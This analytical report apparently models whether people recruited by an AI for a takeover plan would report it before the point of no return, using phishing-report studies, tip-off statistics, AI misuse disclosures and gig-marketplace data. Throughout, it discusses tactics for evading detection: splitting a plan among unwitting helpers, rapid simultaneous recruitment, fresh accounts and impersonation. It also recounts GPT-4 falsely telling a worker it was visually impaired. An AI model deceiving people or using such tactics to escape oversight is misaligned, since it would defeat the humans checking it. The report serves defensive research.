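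The police could test the claim by comparing how many pupils reported approaches at the schools officers visited and at similar schools they didn't. Semykina says that officers visited a selected number of schools and universities in each region, which makes the comparison possible. Employers who train staff to report approaches by an AI could run the same test. Without it, a rise in reports could mean either that the training works or that the AI is approaching more people.

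### Tip-offs in Russia

Ukrainian military intelligence runs similar operations on enemy territory, where money is also the main motive, according to a representative of the agency quoted by LB.ua. Russia's FSB received about 147,000 tip-offs in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026). The FSB judged almost 16,000 of them, or 11%, significant for an investigation, and said that information from its hotline led to 18 people being prosecuted for terrorism or sabotage. That is about one person for every 8,000 tip-offs. In the same period, the FSB opened 20 cases against people for knowingly false reports.

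The FSB's hotline takes tip-offs on any subject, so a smaller share of them should be useful than of reports to a chatbot that covers only recruitment attempts. The 18 prosecutions also leave out any attack that the FSB stopped without charging anyone. Even so, the Russian figures include an official estimate of how many reports were useful, which the Ukrainian figures lack. If the same 11% applied to the Ukrainian chatbot, about 2,000 of its 18,000 reports would have been worth investigating, and officers would have had to find them among the rest.

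Some of the recruiters in Russia may not be Ukrainian. The Insider's *Russia reports doubling in terrorism cases against minors* (2026) says that the number of teenagers the authorities classed as having committed acts of a terrorist nature rose from 88 to 196 in the first half of 2026. Officials blame online recruitment, while human rights advocates blame entrapment. If the advocates are right, the police recruited some of these teenagers, and counting their cases would exaggerate how often foreign handlers succeed.

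## How quickly users report suspicious messages and accounts

Most people outside Ukraine have no special chatbot for reporting a strange online offer. If they reported one at all, they would probably use the app's report button, or tell their employer if it came to a work address. Platforms and employers have some records of how often and how fast people make such reports, but nearly all of these records concern scams rather than recruitment.

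### How platforms find out

A platform's trust-and-safety team, which handles fraud and abuse, learns of bad accounts in three main ways. The first is user reports, from people who saw the account or received its messages. The second is automated detection, which uses software to look for signs of abuse without waiting for a complaint. The third is tips from other companies, researchers or agencies that have found part of the same operation elsewhere.

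Software finds most of what platforms remove. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. It removed the other 8%, about 13 million, after someone had reported them.

LinkedIn's figures for fake accounts are more lopsided, though the detailed ones are old. WeRSM's *LinkedIn Blocked 7.8 Million Fake Accounts In The Second Half Of 2019* reports that in those six months LinkedIn stopped 7.8 million fake accounts at sign-up, found another 3.4 million itself and restricted 85,600 after members reported them. Member reports therefore led to less than 1% of the total, and to about 2.5% of the accounts that got past sign-up and so could have messaged somebody. For a later period, Social Media Today reports that automated defences blocked 96% of fake accounts.

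These percentages cover only the abuse that platforms found. A scam advertisement that nobody noticed is in neither Meta's 92% nor the remaining 8%. Most of this abuse also happens in bulk, which makes it easier for software to catch because the same link or sign-up pattern recurs. An AI that opened one account and wrote to five people would give the software much less to match. The platform might learn about it only if one of the five reported it.

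People use report buttons that are easy to reach. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a recent example. But clicking that button carries no risk, and a low-quality post is much easier to recognise than a recruiter offering a plausible job.

### An experiment with 14,733 employees

The platform figures don't include how long users took to report. The best measurement of that comes from a workplace study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). Phishing is the use of messages that trick people into giving away passwords or running harmful software. The researchers worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, in random order and at random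 times. Typical emails asked people to check their password or open a parcel delivery note. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that researchers were studying this one.

The company also added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. A checkbox let employees admit that they had already clicked the link or opened the attachment.

| Measure | Result |
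|---|---|
| Fake emails sent | 117,864 |
| Emails on which the employee clicked | 5.67% |
| Emails that led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password | 4.14% |
| Fake emails that the employee reported | 9.4% |
| Employees who took a dangerous action at least once | 25.43% |
| Employees who reported at least one email of any kind | 28.9% |

The 9.4% reporting rate happens to match the share of students who reported in the Dutch experiment, although the two situations have little in common. Employees reported more than twice as many emails as they fell for, but about 87% of the emails led to neither a report nor a dangerous action. The company did not record whether employees opened the emails, so some may never have seen them. Many others presumably saw that something was wrong, deleted the email and told nobody.

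On average, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within fifteen minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. These are shares of the reports, so fewer than 1% of all recipients reported an email within five minutes.

A large group can still raise the alarm quickly. Lain and colleagues consider a phishing campaign aimed at 100 people in a firm of 1,000. They expect between 8 and 25 of the 100 to report it, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". That phrase fits 25 reports but not 8. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one of k reports does so is 1 − 0.9^k. The table shows this chance and the same calculation for the longer periods, using 30% for half an hour.

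| Eventual reports from 100 people | One within 5 minutes | One within 15 minutes | One within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 74% | 88% |
| 8 | 57% | 83% | 94% |
| 25 | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The table includes a rate of 6 reports per 100 recipients because that is about what the least reported of the eight emails drew (832 reports). The most reported drew about 17 per 100 (2,538 reports), well short of 25. Half an hour is therefore a safer expectation than five minutes. The researchers also had to extrapolate, since the company never sent thousands of copies of one email at once. In a real campaign, recipients might warn each other, or each might assume someone else had already reported the email.

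Office workers who used computers for varied tasks reported 22% of the fake emails, compared with 10.2% for people who rarely used a computer and 7.6% for shop staff and others who mostly used one program. A data centre technician's rate would probably be closer to 22%. However, Lain and colleagues are unsure whether their results apply to very small firms or to companies of specialised IT workers, which would include AI developers.

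Reporting did not decline over the 15 months. People who received a message confirming that they had caught a malicious email reported more than those who did not. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the messages, because the group without them included some people who had only ever reported harmless emails. Still, an employer worried about AI recruiters could easily thank people who report.

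The researchers put the accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if spam counts as worth reporting. But most of the correct reports were about the experiment's own fake phishing emails. Employees also reported 7,191 emails from outside the exercise, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. The remaining 18% or so were malicious. A company that didn't send its staff fake emails should expect accuracy closer to 18% than to 68%, and someone would have to sort out the false alarms.

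The experiment also gives an estimate of b, the chance that someone who goes along with a request reports it afterwards. Half of the employees who took a dangerous action saw a training page that explained the trick, so the estimate uses only the other half. Of these, 6% reported the email immediately, and nearly all of those who did ticked the box admitting what they had done. The 6% figure is probably too high for a recruit who had taken money, because the employees had made an embarrassing mistake rather than committed a crime.

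### The first victims act before the first report

People who fall for a phishing email tend to do so quickly. DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a security company's summary of a yearly study by the telecoms company Verizon, gives a median of 49 seconds. NINJIO's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigation Report* (2026), a training company's summary of the latest edition, gives less than 60 seconds from the email to the entry of a password. The later figure may repeat the older measurement.

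In the phishing experiment, by contrast, nine in ten reports took longer than five minutes. The two times may not be measured from the same point, because Lain and colleagues counted from delivery and an email can sit unread for hours. Even so, some people who open a phishing email early will probably have given away a password before anyone reports it. In the example with 100 recipients, about four would take a dangerous action at some point, and a report after five minutes could protect only those who had not yet read the email.

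It may be too late to protect each recipient of a phishing email about a minute after they open it, but a takeover plan as a whole might still be stoppable weeks after the first message. A report that came too late to stop the first person from complying could therefore still give defenders plenty of time to stop the plan.

Recruiters may avoid email. The handlers in Ukraine and the criminals who approached the BBC's reporter used messaging apps, where an employer has no report button and cannot delete other copies of a message. People seem to be somewhat easier to fool by phone. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that in simulated attacks, the median success rate was 40% higher for voice calls, texts and similar methods than for email. Ucar, in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives the click rates as 2% for the phone-based methods and 1.4% for email. These figures do not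 show whether people report suspicious calls and texts less often than emails.

### One report against many copies

One early report can be enough to counter a mass campaign because the messages are alike. Once an analyst confirms that an email is malicious, software can search every inbox for the same sender, link or wording and remove what it finds. During the last five months of the experiment, employees sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails. Lain and colleagues searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails, or about 31 emails for every report.

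Now suppose that an AI sends each of 100 people a different message from a different address, and that nine of them report it. Each report leads the security team to one message, so the other 91 people are no safer than before. If the AI is recruiting, any of the nine reports could in principle expose the whole plan. But an analyst has less reason to take a report seriously when it concerns a single offer of consulting work, which a stranger might honestly send, than when forty copies of the same odd job offer make the campaign obvious.

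Messages that look unrelated can still share a payment account or a server. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news sites that published in about 20 languages and took opposite political sides for different audiences. All ran on the same hosting setup, which let investigators trace them to one operator. The Ukrainian chatbot asks for a handler's nickname and phone number, which would help officers make the same kind of link. An AI could use a new account for every recruit, but then it would have to get many more accounts past the software that blocks fake sign-ups.

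Personalising messages might also change how many recipients report them, but there is little evidence about this. The most relevant recent study, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), compared AI-written phishing messages with four increasing levels of detail about the workplace. Participants judged how convincing the messages were and said what they would do about them. They knew that the messages were simulated, and the Dutch students' predictions showed how unreliable such answers can be. The study examined which details made a message more believable and which made it more suspicious. If some details do arouse suspicion, an AI that included everything it knew about someone might be reported more often than one that wrote a bland note.

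The field studies cited here also don't show how often people report personalised messages written by an AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees, and treats clicking and reporting as separate outcomes because one person may do both. But the emails were sent between June 2016 and February 2020, before AI-written phishing was a practical concern. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year, but it examined how training and emotional cues affect people's susceptibility to phishing. A company that already runs phishing exercises could measure reporting of AI-personalised messages fairly easily, by sending them to half its staff and generic emails to the rest, then comparing how often each group reports them.

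### What AI companies learn from outsiders

An AI developer can sometimes discover an operation before anyone has received a deceptive message, because the person preparing the messages is its customer. Recipients usually cannot tell which model wrote a message, so they would not know which developer to warn. They would have to report the message to a platform first, and the platform would have to pass the report on.

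Anthropic describes nine influence operations, or covert attempts to sway public opinion, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found two of them after tips from outside the company. INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, helped expose a user producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led to a user in Kenya who was generating political tweets in batches of 50. Anthropic says it found the other seven through its own detection and investigations.

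OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a lead from Meta prompted an investigation of an account, probably Russian, that wrote articles for African news sites. Specialists and other companies supplied all three tips, and there is no sign that an ordinary recipient of the material alerted either AI developer. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic says its automated safeguards and its own investigators found the accounts.

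Neither company says when the three operations exposed by tips began, so the time to discovery is unknown. More is known about the timing of the network of 70 news sites, which Anthropic found itself. Its operators created most of their fake commenting accounts in June and July 2025. On 11 September, 6 to 15 weeks later, Anthropic detected signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

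The ban came no earlier than December, since the report covers only operations disrupted from then on. If Anthropic noticed the articles on the day they appeared, as its wording suggests, handling took at least eleven weeks. The network had hardly any real readers, so investigators had little reason to hurry, and they would presumably treat a suspected takeover attempt as more urgent. In another case, a Russian team began building software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026. Anthropic had banned its accounts by the end of August, so discovery and handling together took at most about 15 weeks.

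The case closest to recruitment by an AI took place in Syria. An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted information about Uyghur units in the Syrian army but spoke no Arabic. The operator used Claude to pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator then used Claude to write to them in Syrian dialect over several days, offering payment. Claude translated the replies as they came in and scored how approachable each person was. Anthropic banned the accounts but mentions no report from anyone the operator approached.

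In another operation, accounts that probably belonged to users in China used ChatGPT to draft emails offering paid consulting to American state officials and policy analysts. The drafts praised the recipient's career, stayed vague about the work and suggested a call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone sent the emails or answered them. A recipient would have had no crime to report, and the email provider's filters and report button would no longer have applied once the conversation moved to a call.

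People may be even less suspicious of a message that seems to come from someone they know. In one operation, which Anthropic links to an Iranian opposition group, operators told Claude to study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. An AI could approach a technician in the same way, by impersonating a former colleague.

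Some operators also abuse the reporting system. According to OpenAI, people linked to Chinese law enforcement described filing abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts, and Anthropic found an Iranian unit that had built a bot for mass reports on Telegram. An AI could use this tactic to try to get the account of a recruit who spoke out suspended. It could also intercept complaints, as the copies of the Ukrainian chatbot do. OpenAI describes a scam with a fake website for the FBI's online crime centre, where clicking "file a complaint" took victims to an impostor on Telegram.

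### Why recruits would probably be slower

Recruits could well report at a lower rate than the 9.4% in the phishing experiment, because a recruit who reports would lose pay and might have to admit to a crime. An employee who gets a phishing email is a potential victim, has nothing to gain from the email, and can report it with one click.

On the other hand, people might report bribe offers more often than phishing emails. Phishing is so common that deleting an email without telling anyone is a normal response. Very few people are offered a bribe to tamper with a server cabinet, and someone who was might be alarmed enough to tell a manager, as the Tesla employee did. The phishing data cannot show which effect is larger.

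The five-minute figure is even harder to apply to recruits. A phishing email contains the whole attack, so a careful reader can judge it at once. The recruiters in the Tesla case and in Ukraine held back the real request, and an easy reporting button makes no difference until that request arrives. Employers could shorten t somewhat by asking staff to report unusual approaches before anyone asks them to do something wrong, though many of those reports would be about genuine recruiters and people who were only being friendly.

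## Recruits who do not know what their task is for

An unwitting recruit may never receive an openly criminal request. The woman in Mykolaiv thought the bomb in her bag was money, so she had nothing to report to the Ukrainian chatbot.

### What has to happen before a report

Before people report a task, they have to notice something wrong with it, judge it serious enough to trouble somebody about, and know whom to tell. Let n be the chance that a recruit notices, s the chance that someone who notices judges the matter serious, and k the chance that this person then knows where to take it. The chance of a report is at most

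n × s × k

It is only an upper limit, because a recruit who gets through all three may still keep quiet out of fear, loyalty or a wish to be paid.

Someone who has read an offer of money to tamper with a server has already noticed something odd, so n is close to one and the main doubt is what the person does next. For a courier with a sealed box, n may be close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that one courier in ten notices anything odd, half of those think it serious, and half of those know whom to call. Then at most 2.5% will report. Teaching everybody the right number to call would raise that limit to 5%, and persuading everyone who notices to take it seriously would raise it to 10%. These measures can't raise it further, because the other 90% have noticed nothing.

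Even a courier who notices something odd about an errand has good reason to ignore it, because strangers often pay for unusual errands and nearly all such errands are innocent. A shop may want to check on its own staff, for example, or somebody may be planning a practical joke. A recruiter who poses as the authorities, as some did in Ukraine, can make even a violent task seem legitimate.

Casual workers also have more trouble knowing whom to tell. The data centre technician could go to a security manager, but a freelance courier may have only a support form meant for late payments, or a police officer who will want to know what crime has taken place.

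### The question a hired worker asked GPT-4

OpenAI described an early case in March 2023, when it released its model GPT-4. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. It asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot that couldn't solve it. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

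Researchers helped the model with parts of the process, so the test is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone. It tells us more about the worker, who noticed that the request was odd, since CAPTCHAs exist to tell people from machines, but carried on after asking the client and getting a plausible answer. The question was about who the client was, so even an honest answer would not have told the worker what the client wanted from the website.

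Some people take an odd job without being told why it needs doing. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper El País, describes an offer on RentAHuman, a marketplace set up for AI agents to hire people. The job paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. It was probably harmless, but the listing gave no reason for it, and someone still did it.

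### What compartmentation does to reports

Compartmentation is dividing a plan so that each participant knows only a small part of it. Intelligence services use it so that one arrest does not expose everybody. Compartmentation lowers n because a harm that would be obvious from the whole plan may not be visible in any one part. It also makes each report less useful. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by the legal scholar Joshua Krook, describes a hypothetical AI that splits the preparations for a terrorist attack into five legal errands and gives each to a different person. None of the five would know about the attack, so one who went to the police could report only a single lawful purchase or booking.

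In a human conspiracy, the leader usually has to brief a few lieutenants, who can then reveal the most about the plan. Krook compares a team of AI agents to a gang with several layers of management, whose separate branches may know little or nothing of each other. If AI agents fill every layer between the planner and the courier, defenders would lose their best-informed potential witnesses, though the agents' messages to one another might survive in logs.

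Dividing a plan also creates problems for the planner. Each person does less, so the plan needs more people. A worker who doesn't know what a task is for can't tell when it has gone wrong or choose a sensible substitute when a shop has run out of something. They have to come back with questions, and each answer tells them a little more. Some tasks are also hard to disguise, however little the planner explains. Anyone who carries a device into a data centre and fits it inside a cabinet knows where they are and roughly what they have just done.

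### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known argument that an AI could take over with almost no warning from the people it uses comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He set it out in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. Yudkowsky calls his example a lower bound, because he expects a sufficiently powerful AI to manage at least this much. It rests on five premises:

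1. Human ability sets no ceiling for such an AI. Yudkowsky's comparison is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people knew about the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also expects the AI to learn from much less evidence than people need.
2. The AI can get physical materials through the internet. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and the company ships the proteins.
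3. It can find a pair of hands. It bribes or persuades "some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix the proteins.
4. That one act ends its dependence on people. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air.
5. The machines spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment, so nobody gets a second try.

If all five hold, the evidence on how often people refuse or report hardly matters. The plan needs one person for perhaps an afternoon, and it can no longer be stopped once the mixture works, or soon after. A helper who grew uneasy and called the police the next morning would probably be too late.

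The helper in the third premise doesn't know that the client is an AI, but could still wonder what the liquid does. Yudkowsky's wording covers only ignorance of the employer. The plan is safe from a report only if the helper also doesn't know what the task is for, or if the bribe is large enough to stop questions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On AGI Ruin*. He tells readers who dislike the nanotechnology example to ignore it, because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent system that can speak to people simply wins. He is very confident that an AI much smarter than people could get anyone who reads its text to do what it wants. He withholds his reasons because he thinks publishing them would be unwise, so readers cannot check them.

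### Replies to the argument

*Contra EY*, a 2022 essay replying to Yudkowsky, breaks his plan into engineering steps and disputes his unstated assumption that the AI could carry them out without much trial and error. New technologies have usually taken decades. By the essay's count, 27 years passed between the Wright brothers' first efforts and the first mass-produced aeroplane, and 40 between Einstein's theory of relativity and the atomic bomb. It predicts that an AI would need people for at least 30 years before robots could replace them. Those examples measure how long people took, so the number of years is a poor guide to an AI. The AI's dependence on people is the stronger point, because every failed attempt means another order, delivery and laboratory session.

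A physicist who writes as titotal examined the nanotechnology itself in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build structures from diamond-like materials atom by atom, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, worked on diamond surfaces for ten months and got a few poorly resolved images before switching to silicon. Yudkowsky's first stage instead uses proteins, which living cells already build, but titotal doubts that protein machines would solve the chemical problems of the later stages.

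titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck for an AI too. People have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and they work at human speed. An automated laboratory would avoid this, but people would have to build it first. If an AI tried such a project, titotal thinks defenders would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it, provided they bothered to look.

Repeated failure would also make it harder to keep helpers ignorant. As titotal notes, a large part of engineering is finding out what went wrong with the last experiment. A helper who only pours one liquid into another can't explain why nothing happened. To do that, they would have to examine the result and rule out mistakes, and they would probably form an opinion about what the liquid was supposed to do. Specialists also tend to work near colleagues and safety officers, who can ask questions.

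Specialists still can't be relied on to give warning. Contract laboratories often work for clients who keep their purposes confidential, so a biochemist may think it normal not to know what a sample is for. A new design might also resemble nothing the biochemist was trained to recognise.

Commenters on titotal's post argue at length about whether an AI's human helpers would talk. One imagines a million superintelligent AIs commanding an obedient nation whose people serve only as "actuators", the parts of a machine that move on command. The reply is that some of those people would surely tip somebody off unless the AIs could control minds, in which case they would hardly need nanotechnology. That is a good answer to a plan that needs a nation of willing accomplices, but it works less well against a plan that relies on ignorance, because an AI doesn't have to control the minds of people who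 think their job is ordinary.

Suppliers are another obstacle. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Their staff may notice something that a hired helper would miss, and are more likely to know whom to tell. But comparing sequences finds known dangers, and Yudkowsky's AI would be ordering something new. Checking the customer is more useful against a new design because it doesn't depend on recognising the sequence, but it would still fail if the AI had recruited someone with a real laboratory and a clean record.

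The disagreement is mostly about how many attempts the AI would need. If one beaker is enough, the helper's conscience is irrelevant, but if the AI needs a hundred beakers over two years, someone has many chances to wonder what they are for. Nobody has observed an AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes, so neither side can test how many attempts it would need. But a takeover doesn't have to involve nanotechnology, and an AI that only needed equipment moved or premises rented could already find unwitting helpers online.

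### A marketplace with a queue of applicants

RentAHuman opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, examines the 303 job postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Job postings | 303 |
| Posted through the website | 204 |
| Posted through programmatic channels | 99 |
| Labelled as posted by a human | 300 |
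| Median pay per worker | $25 |
| Applications | 50,953 |
| Postings flagged by simple screening rules | 52, one of them wrongly |

A programmatic channel lets software post a job without anyone opening the website. A person may still have written or approved the posting, so the 99 jobs may not all have come from independent AI agents. Some do look automated, though. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them.

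Only three of the 303 postings carried any label other than "human", so at least 96 of the 99 programmatic ones were labelled "human". A worker could not have told from the label whether a machine was doing the hiring.

The number of applications is uncertain, because the study's breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. Even that lower figure is about 99 applications per posting, although a few very popular jobs raise the average and the median was 29. With that many people waiting, an AI could almost immediately replace anyone who refused, so a silent refusal would barely delay the plan.

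Seven of the postings asked workers to phone an organisation and submit the answer online. In one case, the worker had to confirm a public institution's opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar classify all seven as reconnaissance and think software collected the answers without anyone reading them. The request about opening hours may well have been harmless, but they point out that such a request looks harmless whatever the client wants the answer for.

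The researchers also had trouble telling. One of the postings they labelled as relevant to security was a request to meet a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Krook quotes the same posting and says that some people use the site just to post something amusing. If two researchers looking for abuse could not dismiss the errand as a joke, the person carrying the drink could hardly have recognised a real plot behind it.

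Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, such as searching for requests to create accounts or to move the conversation off the platform. The rules flagged 52 postings, and the researchers judged 51 of these to be abusive. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the postings and tested them on the same ones. Their six classes of abuse also contain only about 35 postings in total, fewer than the 51 reported here. The rules suit crude fraud, and none is aimed at reconnaissance. The researchers accept that a careful client could evade them by rewording a request.

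The operator of a marketplace can also compare postings, which no worker can do. The study found 55 groups of postings with nearly identical titles, and one account that had used three different names. A moderator who looked at everything an account had requested might recognise a plan that a worker could not infer from a single errand. An AI could spread its requests over several accounts or sites, and the operators would then have to share what they knew to recognise the plan.

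AI still hires few people through RentAHuman. The site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, but a profile does not necessarily belong to an active worker. Pérez Colomé cites a study by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, of 779 listings. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 "agent" or "bot", and 31 "other". YeckehZaare warns that nobody can verify the labels from public data. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from people who run or use agents, and only about half of the jobs need somebody to be physically present.

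The share of listings without a "human" label was about 13% in that study, compared with 1% in February. More agents may be hiring, or more of them may be identifying themselves. An artist, Peter Weiler, wanted to try out the platform and hired a worker in Budapest, who stood in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

### Would stricter liability make workers speak up?

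Workers might ask more questions if the law punished them for not asking. Krook examines, mainly under English law, who would be liable for a crime that an AI organised. His five scenarios range from an AI that breaks the law against its user's wishes to a network of agents that hire one another, and in all of them the hired worker's liability depends on what the worker knew. To be liable for assisting a crime, a person must at least know the essential facts that make it one.

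Someone who does not know that their task is part of a crime is an "innocent agent", and the law treats whoever set the task as the offender. Krook's example is an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. When an AI sets the task, there may be nobody to convict, because the AI is not a legal person and its user and developer may have neither intended nor foreseen the crime.

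If liability depends on what people know, they seem to have a reason not to ask what their task is for. The law limits this through wilful ignorance, under which a worker who suspects a crime and avoids finding out may count as knowing about it. Krook would go further. He suggests that workers may come to owe a duty of reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, which would make it negligent to do things such as accept a huge unexplained transfer of money. For risks that are common knowledge, he also proposes strict liability, under which a person can be guilty without having intended harm or been careless.

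Rules like these would probably help a little before a job begins. A courier who could be prosecuted over a parcel has a reason to ask what is in it, which raises n. But the courier would most likely ask the client, as the TaskRabbit worker did, and the client can lie. If asking were enough to meet the workers' duty, the rules might do little except lead clients to prepare better cover stories. Defenders would benefit more if workers had to check with the marketplace, or if clients had to prove who they were.

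The same strict liability rules could discourage workers from reporting a job after they have done it. Under present law, a courier who realises afterwards what was in the parcel can go to the police with a fairly good defence, but under strict liability their account would be a confession. The risk of silence already exists to some extent. Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible when they can't identify anyone else, and a worker who suspects this may say nothing.

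Since one effect comes before the job and the other after it, legislators could try to keep the first without the second by imposing a duty to check and giving a full defence to anyone who reports promptly after learning the truth. The threat would then fall mainly on people who work out what they have done and stay silent. There seems to be no direct evidence on how hired workers would respond to either rule. Many might never hear of the rules, since the median job in the February study paid $25 and the postings covered 46 countries.

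### What an unwitting recruit can still supply

Once investigators ask, an unwitting recruit may be able to describe the task and show them the client's messages and payments. On RentAHuman, clients state what proof they want and approve it before the site releases the payment, so the worker and the site may both have a record of the finished task. In the February study, 33 postings contained links to outside websites, which could help investigators find out where the results went.

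The worker may also be the only person investigators can find. Krook considers a case where the user has hidden his identity and his conversations with the AI have disappeared. If the AI told the worker that it had decided to do something other than what its user asked, the worker's messages could be the only surviving evidence that the AI was acting on its own. That evidence could matter more than the errand itself to defenders trying to work out whether they face a criminal or an AI out of control.

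Workers who suspect nothing might occasionally reveal such information early by complaining about a client. One of the two researchers who studied RentAHuman applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid. Of 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed that the client had formally hired nobody. A worker who feels cheated has a reason to complain, and the complaint may describe the task in detail. An AI could avoid most of these complaints by paying on time.

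More often, an unwitting recruit will have no reason to speak until something happens. The courier, for example, sees a news report about a fire and recognises the address. The time of the report, t, then depends on when the event that makes the errand look suspicious occurs. If that event is the point of no return, t can be no earlier than T, so the detection window W = T − (t + h) is at most −h, which means the defenders are late by at least the time they take to handle the report.

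The information is worth more if the event is a failed attempt or an early stage of a longer plan, because T is then still ahead. It can also speed up the handling of somebody else's report. Suppose the technician in the invented timeline comes forward on day 12 and names the courier company that delivered the device. Investigators could find the driver, who has nothing to hide and can tell them where he collected it. t would still be day 12, but his evidence could shorten h by days. If the law had made him liable for the parcel regardless of what he knew, he might want to see a lawyer before talking to them.

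## How the number and timing of recruits change the warning

A takeover plan might involve hundreds of people, and the more people an AI approaches, the more likely it is that one of them reports it. But the report may come too late. An AI can hold a thousand conversations at once, and if it approaches everyone on the same day, the plan may be over before any of them has decided what to do.

### A model of the first report

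Suppose an AI approaches N people, including those who refuse. (If four in five refuse, a plan that needs 200 helpers has to approach 1,000.) Let r now be the chance that one approach ever produces a report that defenders recognise, rather than the chance that a person refuses. Some people report sooner than others, so let F(t) be the share of eventual reports that arrive within t days of the approach. If the AI approaches everybody on day 0 and they act independently, the chance of at least one recognised report by day t is

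1 − (1 − rF(t))^N

If the AI spreads its approaches out, someone it contacts on day a has had only t − a days by day t. The chance is then

1 − ∏(1 − rF(t − aᵢ))

where aᵢ is the day on which the AI approaches person i, and the product covers everyone it has approached so far. Defenders who need h days to handle a report must have it by day T − h, so that is the value of t to use.

The inputs in this example are illustrative, not estimates. The AI approaches 1,000 people and r is 0.1%, as it would be if 4% of approaches led to a report and defenders recognised one report in 40. Delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, so F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/30), and half of the eventual reports arrive within three weeks.

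In the fast plan, the AI approaches all thousand people on day 0 and the point of no return is day 7. F(7) is about 0.208, so each person has a 0.0208% chance of producing a recognised report in time. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 19%. In the slow plan, the AI approaches ten people a day for 100 days and the point of no return is day 107.

| Chance of a recognised report | Fast plan | Slow plan |
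|---|---|---|
| At any time, even too late | 63% | 63% |
| Before the point of no return | 19% | 54% |
| In time, with a seven-day handling delay | 0% | 51% |
| In time, with r ten times lower and no handling delay | 2% | 7% |
| In time, with an average delay of 3 days and no handling delay | 59% | 63% |

Recruits have seven days each to talk in the fast plan and about 57 on average in the slow plan. An AI that approached everybody at once could contact about 3,700 people before it faced the same 54% risk of a report as the slow plan. Contacting more people would still raise the risk, to 88% by day 7 with 10,000 people.

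The slow plan also allows a longer warning. It has about a 39% chance of producing a recognised report at least 30 days before the point of no return, whereas the fast plan can give at most seven days' warning.

Getting people to report sooner helps most against the fast plan, where cutting the average delay from 30 days to three triples the chance of a timely report. But if handling takes seven days, even a report on the first afternoon is too late. A burst of reports could also lengthen the handling time, h, by overloading the people who read them. *Terror Queues*, a mathematical model of undercover work against terrorism, treats plots as customers in a queue and agents as servers, so agents who are busy stopping one plot cannot look for another.

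A week would be very quick for a human plot. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, put the average duration of such plots at 270 days, with 95% lasting between 33 and 750 days. Even the slow plan is shorter than that average. An AI could save time by talking to everyone at once, but it would still have to wait for parcels to arrive and for people to finish their shifts.

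The exponential distribution is also a guess. Under it, some people report on the first day, as many recipients of phishing emails do within minutes. But the recruiter in the Tesla case spent 18 days being friendly before he asked for anything. If the AI's first week were only small talk, F(7) would be close to zero, and so would the chance of a timely report, however many people it was talking to.

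### Approaching the riskiest people last

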